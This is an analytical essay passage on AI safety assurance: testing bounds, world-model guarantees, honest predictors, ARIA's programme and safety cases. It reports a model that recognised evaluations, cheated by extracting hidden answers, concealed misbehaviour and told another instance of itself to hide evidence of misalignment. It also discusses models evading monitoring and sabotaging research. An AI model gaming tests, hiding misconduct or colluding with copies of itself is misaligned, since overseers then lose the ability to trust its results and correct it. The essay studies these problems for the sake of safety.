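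Tests of language models often have this problem. Suppose a developer writes ten scenarios, rewords each one 30 times and sees no failure in the 300 prompts. If the rewordings of a scenario always succeed or fail together, the developer has only ten independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 26 per cent, rather than the 1 per cent that 300 independent trials would give. Running the same prompts again with different random seeds may show how much the model's answers vary, but it adds no new scenarios.

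### Use that differs from testing

The bound also applies only to the conditions from which the engineers drew their trials. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Suppose the 300 stops were all on dry floors, but 10 per cent of stops in use are on wet ones. The trials didn't test wet floors, so every wet stop could fail, and the bound for all stops is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 per cent.

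An average failure rate may be almost irrelevant when someone is trying to make a system fail. A prompt that only one ordinary user in a million would type can still get an attacker past a model's safeguards every time.

Updates cause a similar problem, because a fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that there is no limit to how much worse a fix could make the system, and they saw no way to gain confidence in one except to run the software for a long time afterwards. Later statistical methods let an assessor reuse some evidence from before a change if there is good reason to think the change was an improvement. Such a reason is harder to give for a retrained neural network than for a new brake pad, because retraining can alter the network's behaviour on tasks the developers did not mean to affect.

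### Systems that recognise a test

An AI model, unlike a robot with a simple braking program, may be able to tell that it is being tested. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It makes a model's behavior in tests unreliable evidence of its behavior in use, even if the developers choose perfectly realistic tasks, because any clue that reveals the test can change what the model does.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well on those, but violates a premise with probability p whenever it does not recognise a test or is in real use. The probability of a violation in a test is then (1 − r)p, and n clean trials give

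p ≤ 3 / (n(1 − r))

With 300 trials and r = 0, the bound is 1 per cent. If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, the bound rises to 10 per cent, and if it recognises all of them, the trials give no bound. Developers can estimate r by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so this method tends to underestimate both r and the bound.

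METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reported "substantial situational awareness" and reasoning about the evaluation environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that had helped to find one of the Lean bugs. The model also cheated and concealed misbehaviour. In one of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, it tried to instruct another instance of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and reported these problems. It added that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer of them, since those models might have learned to evade detection. In METR's view, traditional tests before release cannot determine whether a model has fewer problems or hides them better, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Running more tests of the same kind would therefore not clarify what a clean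 result means.

### Three results for one model

METR's evaluation of the same model also shows how a measurement can fail to determine the property it is meant to represent. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon on software tasks, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR considered the model to be cheating if it exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy the task prohibited. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

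GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with its standard agent software. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
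| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a safety argument assumes that the model completes fewer than half of all tasks that would take a skilled person 50 hours. The 11.3-hour estimate supports this premise, but the other two contradict it. More runs might narrow the intervals, but they would not show which scoring method fits the premise.

Whether to count cheating as failure or success depends on what the premise is about. If the premise concerns what the model can do, counting cheating as failure is the less cautious option, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Counting it as success may overstate the model's abilities, since copying a leaked answer takes little skill. If the premise is that the model follows the rules of a task, the cheating is direct evidence against it, and a time horizon is the wrong measurement.

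METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, it still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

### Searching for violations

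Random trials are an inefficient way to find rare failures. An engineer who suspects that wet floors are a problem can pour water on one and measure one stop. If the brakes reach only 0.8 m/s², the premise that they reach 1 m/s² on every floor is false. Testing only dry floors would have missed this failure, even after 300 stops. AI developers similarly ask people or other models to look for inputs that violate an assumption.

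If the search finds nothing, the 3/n rule does not apply, because the searchers chose their trials instead of drawing them from ordinary use. The strength of the evidence depends on the searchers' skill, which a developer can measure by planting violations. Searchers who find 18 out of 20 would probably find most other violations of the same kinds, but the test does not measure how well they would find kinds that nobody thought to plant. The result also becomes outdated when attackers get better tools, as the 2026 Lean bugs showed.

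Targeted trials can support a bound on the overall failure rate if the engineers know how often each condition occurs. Suppose 1 per cent of stops are on wet floors. After 300 stops on wet floors without a failure, the engineers can bound the failure rate there at 1 per cent, so failures on wet floors occur in at most 0.01 per cent of all stops. They would need about 30,000 untargeted stops to include 300 on wet floors. The calculation adds the premise that 1 per cent of stops are on wet floors.

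### Comparing the model with the system

Engineers can also replay a log of the real system and check that the mathematical model allows every step. With the gate that counts a deleted folder as one file, the log would stop matching the model as soon as the agent deleted a folder of three files. If that was the agent's first command, it would still be within its limit of five files, so the engineers would learn that a premise of the proof is false before the agent had done any harm.

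For physical quantities, the size of the margin is also evidence. The 3/n rule gives the same bound for 300 stops that barely reach 1 m/s² as for 300 that all reach 1.5 m/s², but the second result is more reassuring. Braking usually gets worse gradually as the floor gets wetter or the pads wear out, so a comfortable margin makes a sudden shortfall less likely. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this reasoning rarely applies to software, which fails on particular combinations of events rather than under increasing stress. A language model that has answered 300 questions correctly may fail on a question that looks almost identical to one of them.

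A comparison covers only the recorded runs and quantities. Even a perfect match over a month cannot rule out a mismatch caused by a command that nobody used that month.

### Checking premises during use

If engineers cannot establish that a premise will always hold, they may still be able to detect when it fails. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a common arrangement for self-driving cars in which a main system proposes an action, a monitor approves or rejects it, and a simpler fallback takes over when necessary.

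The delivery robot could brake gently whenever it enters a corridor and limit its speed if it decelerates at less than 1 m/s². This replaces the premise "every floor allows braking at 1 m/s²" with "the check detects every floor that does not". The new premise is easier to test because the engineers can prepare slippery floors and see whether the robot detects them. The check must also happen before an emergency stop, because a monitor that measures the braking rate only during the stop detects a slippery floor too late to avoid the obstacle.

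Monitors make mistakes too. Suppose the braking premise fails on 1 per cent of stops and the check misses one failure in 20. Multiplying these rates to get an undetected failure on 0.05 per cent of stops assumes that the brakes and the check fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Using several versions made failures rarer, but by much less than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are difficult for every version. Similarly, a small patch of oil halfway along a corridor could cause a braking failure after the check at the entrance has found nothing wrong.

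It can also be hard to tell how well a monitor works. Salako and Muhammad point out that if a monitor makes a car brake and no accident follows, the safe outcome does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened if the car had not braked, and the answer depends on a simulation.

Salako and Muhammad give an invented example in which a monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two unnecessary interventions and two missed dangers. If only ten of those situations were dangerous, the monitor missed 20 per cent of the dangers, despite making just four errors overall. A log that records only "four failures" would not show this, because the same entry could mean four unnecessary interventions. Salako and Muhammad found that claims based on such coarse logs can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to use the data cautiously.

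Monitoring works best when a premise concerns something a program can observe at the right moment. A gate can check who owns a file just before an agent deletes it and block any change of owner until the deletion finishes. No comparable check exists for the premise that a model behaves in use as it did in testing. Developers can watch the model's actions and written reasoning, and METR credits OpenAI's extensive monitoring with revealing relevant incidents. METR also praises OpenAI for not training the model on its written reasoning, since such training could teach it to hide its intentions and make the monitoring less informative.

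### When a certificate lapses

Even a thorough assessment can turn out to be wrong once a system is in use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly this can happen. A certificate should therefore specify the events after which nobody may rely on it until someone has checked the premises again. For the robot, it could lapse when

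- anyone changes the brakes, the sensor or the braking software,
- the robot moves to a building whose floors the engineers have not tested,
- a brake check measures less than 1 m/s², or
- six months pass without a new series of 300 clean stops.

For an AI agent, the list might include a new version of the model, access to another tool, a new group of users, or a newly discovered attack that violates one of the premises. The list helps only if someone can detect these events. Gradual wear and slow changes in how people use a system may go unnoticed, so an expiry date is also useful because it limits how long such changes can undermine the certificate, though a lot can still go wrong in six months.

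Operators can also limit the harm from a false premise by starting small. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) propose extending a system's use in stages, with safe operation at each stage supporting the next. If one robot makes 3,000 independent stops without a lapse, the 3/n rule gives a bound of 0.1 per cent, or an average of at most one lapse per 1,000 stops. That may be enough to justify a second robot in the same building, but not a thousand robots in other hospitals, where the floors may be different and, if each robot made 200 stops a day, the same bound would allow up to 200 lapses a day.

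## Guaranteed safe AI and the dispute over world models

The delivery robot's safety proof needs few assumptions because the robot only drives along corridors. An AI system that writes software, advises doctors or orders chemicals can affect much more of the world, so a proof of its safety needs many more assumptions. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors, including Seshia, Wing and Omohundro, argue that tests alone cannot justify enough confidence in highly capable AI systems. They propose collecting a proof's assumptions in an explicit world model, a mathematical description of the environment that predicts what a system's actions will cause.

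### World model, specification and verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system, in their sense, comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components: a world model that predicts the system's effects, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows that the system satisfies the specification in the world model. One of their examples is a system that decides which DNA sequences a laboratory may synthesise. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the world model describes how molecular structures relate to disease. The AI system can remain a black box if the verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it.

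Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Learned black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
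| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic with learned components for human concepts | Fuzzing from outside |
| 5 | None; the property must hold in every possible world | Formal parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
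| 6 | | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive safety | Coverage of every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same, starting with likely failures |
| 8 | | | A known limit on what remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

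They consider a verifier at level 8 or above necessary for a strong guarantee. However, a high level for one component does not make up for a low level in another. For example, a short, readable proof about a learned simulator would combine the strongest kind of verifier with nearly the weakest kind of world model, and people could rely on the proof only as far as they trusted the simulator.

### Where the conditional lies

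An appendix to the proposal gives a formal definition. A policy π chooses actions on the basis of past observations and actions. A world model m takes the current state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ gives each pair of π and m a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability of a violation, and the verifier calculates or estimates

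ψ(π, m)

The system qualifies if this number is acceptable. The verifier takes only the policy and the world model as inputs, so its result is about the model. To connect that result to the real world, a separate requirement says that the world model must represent every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen. The verifier does not check this requirement, which combines a correspondence assumption with a coverage assumption.

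Suppose the verifier proves that the probability of a violation in the world model is at most p, and that the real probability of any event differs from the model's by at most δ. Then

real probability of a violation ≤ p + δ

If p is 0.000001 and δ is 0.01, the bound is 0.010001, and the model's error accounts for 99.99 per cent of it. Making p a thousand times smaller would reduce the bound only to 0.010000001. Halving δ would nearly halve it.

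Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar calculation for a system that runs for n steps. If the model's probability of being wrong at each step is at most ε, given that it has been right so far, then a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model satisfies it in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. A controller that acts once a second takes 86,400 steps a day, so to keep this lower bound above 99 per cent for one day, ε must be at most about one in 8.6 million.

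A model's average accuracy is also a poor guide to δ when an AI system chooses its own plans. Suppose a planner for the delivery robot can choose among 1,000 routes, and the model is right about all but one, where it treats a glass door as open space. A route picked at random would have a one in 1,000 chance of leading through the door. But if the route through the door looks fastest, a planner searching for the fastest route that passes the verifier will pick it every time. The bound therefore needs a δ that holds for every plan the system might choose.

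### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson criticised proposals of this kind in the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, quotes and answers him in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Omohundro has also replied to him.

Dickson's most basic objection is that nobody has a complete model of the world, so any guarantee will concern only "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations". His example is Perseverance's landing on Mars. Its engineers could guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but they had no proof about the physical landing, and a defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

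Omohundro replies that physicists have complete laws for everything in ordinary human experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models supported by experiments. The physical laws do not help much, because nobody can calculate the behaviour of a cell or a crowd from particle physics. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that physics alone does not supply. The engineering models are more useful but, as with his bridges, only within the range that experience has covered.

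Ammann's better reply is that a model can be incomplete and still be sound. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 40. The robot's proof already works this way, since it assumes only a minimum braking rate. If the true value lies in the model's range, δ is zero. A wider range makes the assumption more credible, but fewer useful actions can then be proved safe.

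Ammann also points out that a model need not include every detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most people. She notes that this simplification has no certified error bound. The example shows that a crude model can support good performance. However, a table-tennis robot can lose a few points to modelling errors and still win, whereas a single error may be unacceptable in a safety-critical system.

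Effects on other people's systems are harder to bound. Another critic asks how anyone could prove that a program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of ordinary requests. The world model would have to include the code of every server the program might contact. Omohundro proposes instead to build servers that provably withstand a specified class of attackers. He concedes that the transition could be very dangerous, because older systems would remain vulnerable.

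Dickson next objects that even a perfect set of rules predicts nothing without "sufficiently detailed and complete initial conditions data". Ammann answers that only exact predictions need complete data. For a proof like the robot's, measured limits are enough. Omohundro's general answer to such difficulties is to design systems that people can verify. This should work for a chip, whose manufacturer chooses the materials and can measure them. It helps much less with a patient's body, which nobody designed and where a missing measurement may leave a range of possible values too wide to be useful.

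Dickson would find the proposal more reasonable if it promised only rough estimates of failure rates, but he thinks its advocates mostly expect proofs that "effectively guarantee failure rates of 0%". Ammann calls this a false choice and distinguishes three kinds of proof. The strongest proves that something never happens, such as two subsystems running at the same time. Another proves a limit on a probability, for example that a part has at most a 1 per cent chance of overheating. The weakest proves that an estimate would become correct given enough computing time. Ammann acknowledges that this last kind does not make the estimate trustworthy at any particular moment, because the calculation may not yet have covered every way the system could fail.

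She is right that a proof can establish a nonzero probability. But applying any of these results to a real system requires adding δ, which is usually an estimate. Dickson's description therefore fits the final figure even when the proof is exact.

He also expects guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be enough if the system has a simple backup controller. Before each action, the verifier checks that the backup could still return the system to safety within the next few steps. This method suits robots because they can usually stop and wait. It offers less protection against an AI system that publishes dangerous instructions, because a backup controller cannot undo the publication once people have read them.

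Dickson's unanswered objection is that, even with a proof checker, outsiders cannot independently confirm that a certificate fits a particular physical system. Omohundro hopes that hardware with proved properties will help, including sensors that provably reveal only what the parties to an agreement have allowed. A buyer would then need to know that the installed sensor matches its own proof. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 thesis of a British research programme, treats the problem as unsolved. She writes that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe it describes the system in front of them, and that vendors may need ways to offer checkable proofs without revealing sensitive information.

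### Which disagreements are empirical

Both sides agree that the guarantee is about a model, so part of the dispute is only about whether "guarantee" is a fair word. How small δ can be is an empirical question, and the answer differs by domain. For software that translates programs from C to Rust, the world model consists of limits on the programs' inputs and a description of what attackers can do. For DNA screening, the world model has to predict disease from molecular structure. Researchers could test such a model by recording its predictions for new cases and counting how often the true result falls outside the predicted range.

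Dalrymple and colleagues argue that if AI systems can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This does not quite follow, because a system can carry out a plan with a model that is accurate only about that plan, whereas a safety guarantee needs a model that is accurate about every plan the system might choose. The accurate model might also exist only in the system's parameters, where nobody can audit it. They also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Making the assumptions explicit is useful, but it does not reduce δ.

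They leave open whether an understandable world model is easier to build than an understandable policy. The rules of chess are far simpler than any policy that plays chess well, which suggests that the world model will sometimes be easier. But people invented the rules of chess, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for an economy.

Much also depends on how quickly AI can take over the work of modelling and proving, which Ammann calls a key crux. Omohundro cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026, and the Lean proofs OpenAI published that October suggest the experts were roughly right. But those proofs are about mathematics, and do not show that AI systems can build the accurate models of factories, hospitals or markets that are needed here.

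### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

If the world model is itself a neural network, training might produce one whose predictions make harmful actions look safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem about this risk for a predictor Q that estimates the probability that statements in ordinary language are true. The paper sets out requirements for such a system but does not include a finished algorithm for preparing its training data.

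Bengio and colleagues rely on two features of the training. First, the data separate facts from claims. For example, "the drug is safe" might become "the manufacturer wrote that the drug is safe", and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the drug is safe. Second, training scores predictions only against a fixed dataset, never by what happens after people act on them, and in this sense the predictor is disinterested. Its target is Pₙ, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would derive from the same n examples and the same starting beliefs.

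A guardrail filters the predictor's answers. The designers choose a harmful event H, such as people losing the ability to shut the system down. The guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability q of H with and without the answer, then compares the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)). If releasing the answer would raise the log-odds by α or more, the system withholds it. For example, a rise in probability from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 raises the log-odds by about 0.69. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit L over the whole deployment, compared with never answering.

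The simplest result has two premises:

1. With enough computation, Q approaches Pₙ.
2. If the guardrail used Pₙ itself, the total rise would be at most L.

Bengio and colleagues conclude that the total rise for the trained predictor also ends up at L or below. This step needs a safety margin, because the guardrail switches abruptly at α. If the rise for some answer is exactly α under Pₙ, the ideal system withholds that answer, but a system whose predictor always estimates slightly too low releases it, however close the predictor gets to Pₙ. Their accuracy assumption also allows errors on a shrinking share of queries, which could include a dangerous one.

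Nobody can calculate Pₙ for a realistic dataset, so the evidence for accuracy must be indirect. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking whether the predictor treats paraphrases and translations of a statement alike, handles contradictions correctly and distinguishes "X is true" from "someone wrote X". A failure would count against the premise, but a predictor with a consistent bias could pass these tests. Researchers could also build small artificial worlds, calculate Pₙ exactly and measure how far Q is from it, though the result might not hold in larger worlds.

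The guardrail premise is difficult because small rises in the log-odds of H can add up. If each answer raises the log-odds by 0.01 and the rises add, 1,000 answers raise them by 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A harm with an initial probability of one in a million would then have a probability of about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a limit on each answer does not imply a limit on the whole deployment. Good evidence would be a proof that, in a particular deployment, the total rise never exceeds the sum of the individual rises. The designers could then allow at most 1,000 answers and limit each to a rise of L/1,000.

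Both premises leave open what happens before training has converged, and developers always stop at some finite point. The main theorem therefore adds a condition on training. It sorts all possible predictors into bands with a similar loss, the number that measures how far a predictor is from Pₙ. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. At every stage of training,

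probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is short. In each band, the dangerous share is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the probability is at most one in 10,000. If C is a million instead, the bound is 1, which any probability satisfies. The safety claim therefore depends on the sizes of C and R, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can compute either directly in practice.

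They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users over 100 critical turns each, which requires the predictor to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1 per cent of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. But the theorem does not assume independence, and neural networks often make related errors. If a single flaw, such as treating flattery as harmless, caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1 per cent.

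The argument for a small C is that disinterested training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Bengio and colleagues formalise this as a symmetry. In a simple example, published predictions influence whether a number moves up or down by one, and swapping up and down leaves the world unchanged. A predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from every starting point, because it would have to push upwards at 0, where the symmetry allows no push in either direction. It could still hold the number at 0. Bengio and colleagues require the training process to respect such symmetries, which they say is difficult to test from outside.

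Evidence against a small R or C is easier to obtain than evidence for it. Researchers can train many predictors from different random starts and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small. They can also test whether anything that affects training, such as the gradients that determine each update, predicts which networks are dangerous. A strong correlation would suggest that C is large. A search that found no dangerous predictors would not show that R is small, because R describes networks before training. Almost no random network has a loss as low as a trained one, so researchers cannot sample low-loss networks simply by generating networks at random.

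Even if all these premises hold, the theorem measures danger by Pₙ, which can miss real hazards. If the dataset contains no sign that a compound is poisonous, Pₙ may rate a recipe containing it as safe, and a perfectly trained predictor would do the same. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether the data are good enough for Pₙ to recognise the relevant hazards, and they exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The theorem is about whether training produces a dangerous predictor, so δ must still account for the difference between Pₙ and the real world.

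### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has run a programme on these ideas since mid-2024, with Dalrymple as its first director. According to Ammann, who now directs it, the original plan was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". The plan set aside £18 million to adapt AI models to the task.

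In November 2025, the programme changed course. Dalrymple explains why in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the skills that ARIA had planned to pay a specialised team to develop. Shortly before applications for that funding closed, he told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping the selection at once, and the chief executive agreed. The £18 million went to the programme's other main strand, a set of open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

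Ammann's May 2026 thesis adds a political reason, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient. Its tools should help large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs, and help a small team of people check the parts that matter most. Ammann expects trust to depend more on the specifications and assumptions as AI systems take over the search for proofs, so the programme also funds ways to find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

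Neither reason for the pivot concerns the accuracy of world models, so it is not evidence for or against Dickson's objections. But the first applications after it will be in cybersecurity, where those objections are weakest. In the interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, whose operators now use the internet to send data that once travelled along dedicated wires. He chose information technology partly because results come faster there. Engineers can specify exactly which messages a firewall may pass, and can prove that it blocks the rest without modelling the weather or human behaviour.

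Dalrymple also expects AI companies to train their models on such tasks, because a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. The Lean bugs of 2026 showed that cheating one is still possible. The programme's longer-term aims still include balancing energy grids and designing clinical trials, for which a small δ will be much harder to establish. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects the most important applications to come after that.

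## Safety cases and what a certificate may claim

Even with a proof that a firewall blocks every forbidden message, someone must still judge whether the firewall, its hardware and the people who run it are safe enough together for a power company to install it. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power set out the reasons for such a judgement in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can include a proof, but a proof assistant cannot check whether the level of safety is acceptable.

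### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the robot stops before fixed obstacles". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report. An argument is the rule that connects evidence or smaller claims to the claim they support. Engineers keep splitting large claims until each one is small enough to support directly.

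Part of a safety case for the delivery robot might look like this, with the support for each claim after the arrow:

```
1    The robot is acceptably safe for deliveries
     on the ground floor                             <- 1.1 to 1.3
1.1  It stops before fixed obstacles                 <- proof, and a to g
     a  Its speed never exceeds 2 m/s                <- governor test
     b  Its brakes slow it by at least 1 m/s²        <- 300 stops
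     c  The brakes act within 0.2 s                  <- 300 stops
     d  The sensor is right to within 0.1 m          <- 300 readings
     e  Obstacles stand still, and the robot sets
        off with a reading above 2.5 m               <- corridor survey
     f  "Obstacle" in the proof covers every fixed
        thing the robot could hit                    <- corridor survey
     g  The proof is valid                           <- two checkers
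1.2  It does not run into people                     <- no support yet
1.3  It does not block fire exits                    <- no support yet
```

Claims a to e are the proof's five assumptions, and each needs its own evidence. The proof supports only the step from these claims to claim 1.1. Claims f and g cover its definitions and its trusted base. Anyone who accepts claims a to g must also accept claim 1.1. The proof does not support claim 1.2 or 1.3, so this evidence does not justify accepting claim 1.

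Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence, including formal methods, expert judgement and data from operation. A checker's output is evidence in their sense, since it supports claim g. But the theorem also serves as an argument, because it connects the measurements with the claim about stopping. Any doubt about the measurements carries over in full to that claim.

Traditional safety cases rely on a system that engineers designed to a full specification and that changes only when someone redesigns it. Lee and colleagues explain why AI systems fit this pattern badly. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it, and they often lack agreed right answers to test it against. A vendor may also update its model without telling the companies that build on it.

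*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines the claims a safety case might make about a very capable model. Its example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. To prevent this, developers would try to make the agent honest by training it through debate, in which another AI system points out flaws in its output. They would keep training it during deployment so that it stays honest. A mathematician might prove that honest answers win an idealised debate. The safety case would also need to claim that training explored enough strategies to find the honest one, and that the agent remains honest at work. These claims are about a particular neural network, so they would need the same kind of evidence as claims about the robot's brakes.

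### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a step in a safety case might fail. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished reasons to think a conclusion is false from reasons to think the evidence does not support it. For the claim about braking, a measured stop at 0.8 m/s² would be a defeater of the first kind. The discovery that the engineers' instrument reads too high would be a defeater of the second kind, since the brakes might still be fine.

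Suppose a reviewer notices that all 300 test stops took place on level floors, while the robot's route includes a ramp that drops 1 m in every 20. Gravity reduces the braking rate by about 0.49 m/s² on the way down, so a robot that brakes at 1.4 m/s² on level floors brakes at only about 0.9 m/s² on the ramp. The engineers could answer the defeater by fitting stronger brakes and repeating the tests on the ramp. They could also keep the robot off the ramp, but the safety case would then need a new claim that the robot never takes that route, and this claim has defeaters too, such as someone editing the robot's map. If they do neither, the defeater stays on record as unresolved, and a named person has to decide whether to accept the risk.

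Defeaters can apply to any part of the case:

| Step | Defeater | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| From test stops to the braking rate | The route has a ramp, and all tests were on level floors | Keep the robot off the ramp and test that it refuses such routes |
| From the survey to "obstacle" | A heavy curtain returns no echo to the sensor | Remove the curtain and repeat the survey |
| From the checkers' verdicts to a valid proof | Lean's developers have fixed a soundness bug since the check | Check the proof again with the repaired version |
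| From stopping to safe deliveries | A robot that has stopped may block a fire exit | None yet, so the defeater stays open |

Writing the objections down makes it harder for the engineers to collect only favourable evidence, and lets later readers see which doubts the engineers considered and how they dealt with them. A case with no open defeaters may still be wrong, because its reviewers may have missed some, just as the reviewer would have missed the ramp without walking the route.

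### How aviation credits formal proofs

Aviation has had formal rules for counting proofs as evidence in certification since 2011. Developers of airborne software usually follow DO-178C, a standard from the American organisation RTCA that aviation authorities accept as a way to show compliance with their regulations. It has up to 71 objectives, and more of them apply when a failure would have worse consequences. Developers traditionally met the verification objectives through reviews and tests, but the 2011 supplement DO-333 lets them use formal analysis for many of these objectives instead. Before the supplement was published, Airbus had already used proofs to replace some of the tests of individual functions in software for the A380.

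To get this credit under DO-333, developers have to write the model in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning and justify the claim that their method is sound. They also have to describe and justify every assumption, for instance about the range of the input data or the computer that will run the program, and an unexplained assumption is a reason to refuse credit. If the proof is about source code, they must show that the compiled program keeps the property. These requirements cover the trusted base and the bridge assumptions.

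Some tests remain compulsory whatever the developers prove. Developers must run the compiled program on the target computer, because a proof about code cannot establish that the code and the hardware work together. For example, a processor might handle an interrupt differently from how its manual describes.

Engineers normally find untested code by measuring which parts of a program their tests have executed. A proof does not execute the program, so it provides no such measurement. DO-333 therefore requires other evidence that the set of requirements is complete and that the program contains no unintended code or data flows. A check like this could have drawn attention to lean-zip's archive parser, which no theorem covered.

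DO-178C is a poor fit for neural networks because it calls for developers to trace code back to requirements, and nobody can say which requirement a single trained parameter serves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been developing an alternative called learning assurance, which adds evidence about the data and the training process. In a 2023 study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, EASA tried formal methods on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, including proofs that small changes in the sensor data cause only small changes in the estimate. EASA issued a second version of its guidance in 2024 and opened consultation on draft specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. At the start of 2026, developers of neural networks for aircraft had draft rules but nothing with DO-178C's long record of use.

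### Verification and validation in the Singapore Consensus

The closest thing to an agreed vocabulary for general-purpose AI comes from an April 2025 conference in Singapore with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) summarises the research priorities on which the participants broadly agreed. It defines verification as providing "qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees" that a system meets its specification, so both a proof and a test report count. Validation means ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. Assurance is the whole process of determining whether a system performs as intended, and it requires suitable specification, validation, design and implementation as well as verification.

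Under these definitions, a flawless proof supplies part of one ingredient of assurance. The robot that satisfies its specification by driving into a wall would pass verification but fail validation. Song and colleagues also treat quantitative risk assessment for AI as an important open research area, and say that better methods would reduce the need for large safety margins. Developers who want to quantify a bridge assumption about a language model must therefore work with methods that are still immature.

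### OpenAI's safety cases for training

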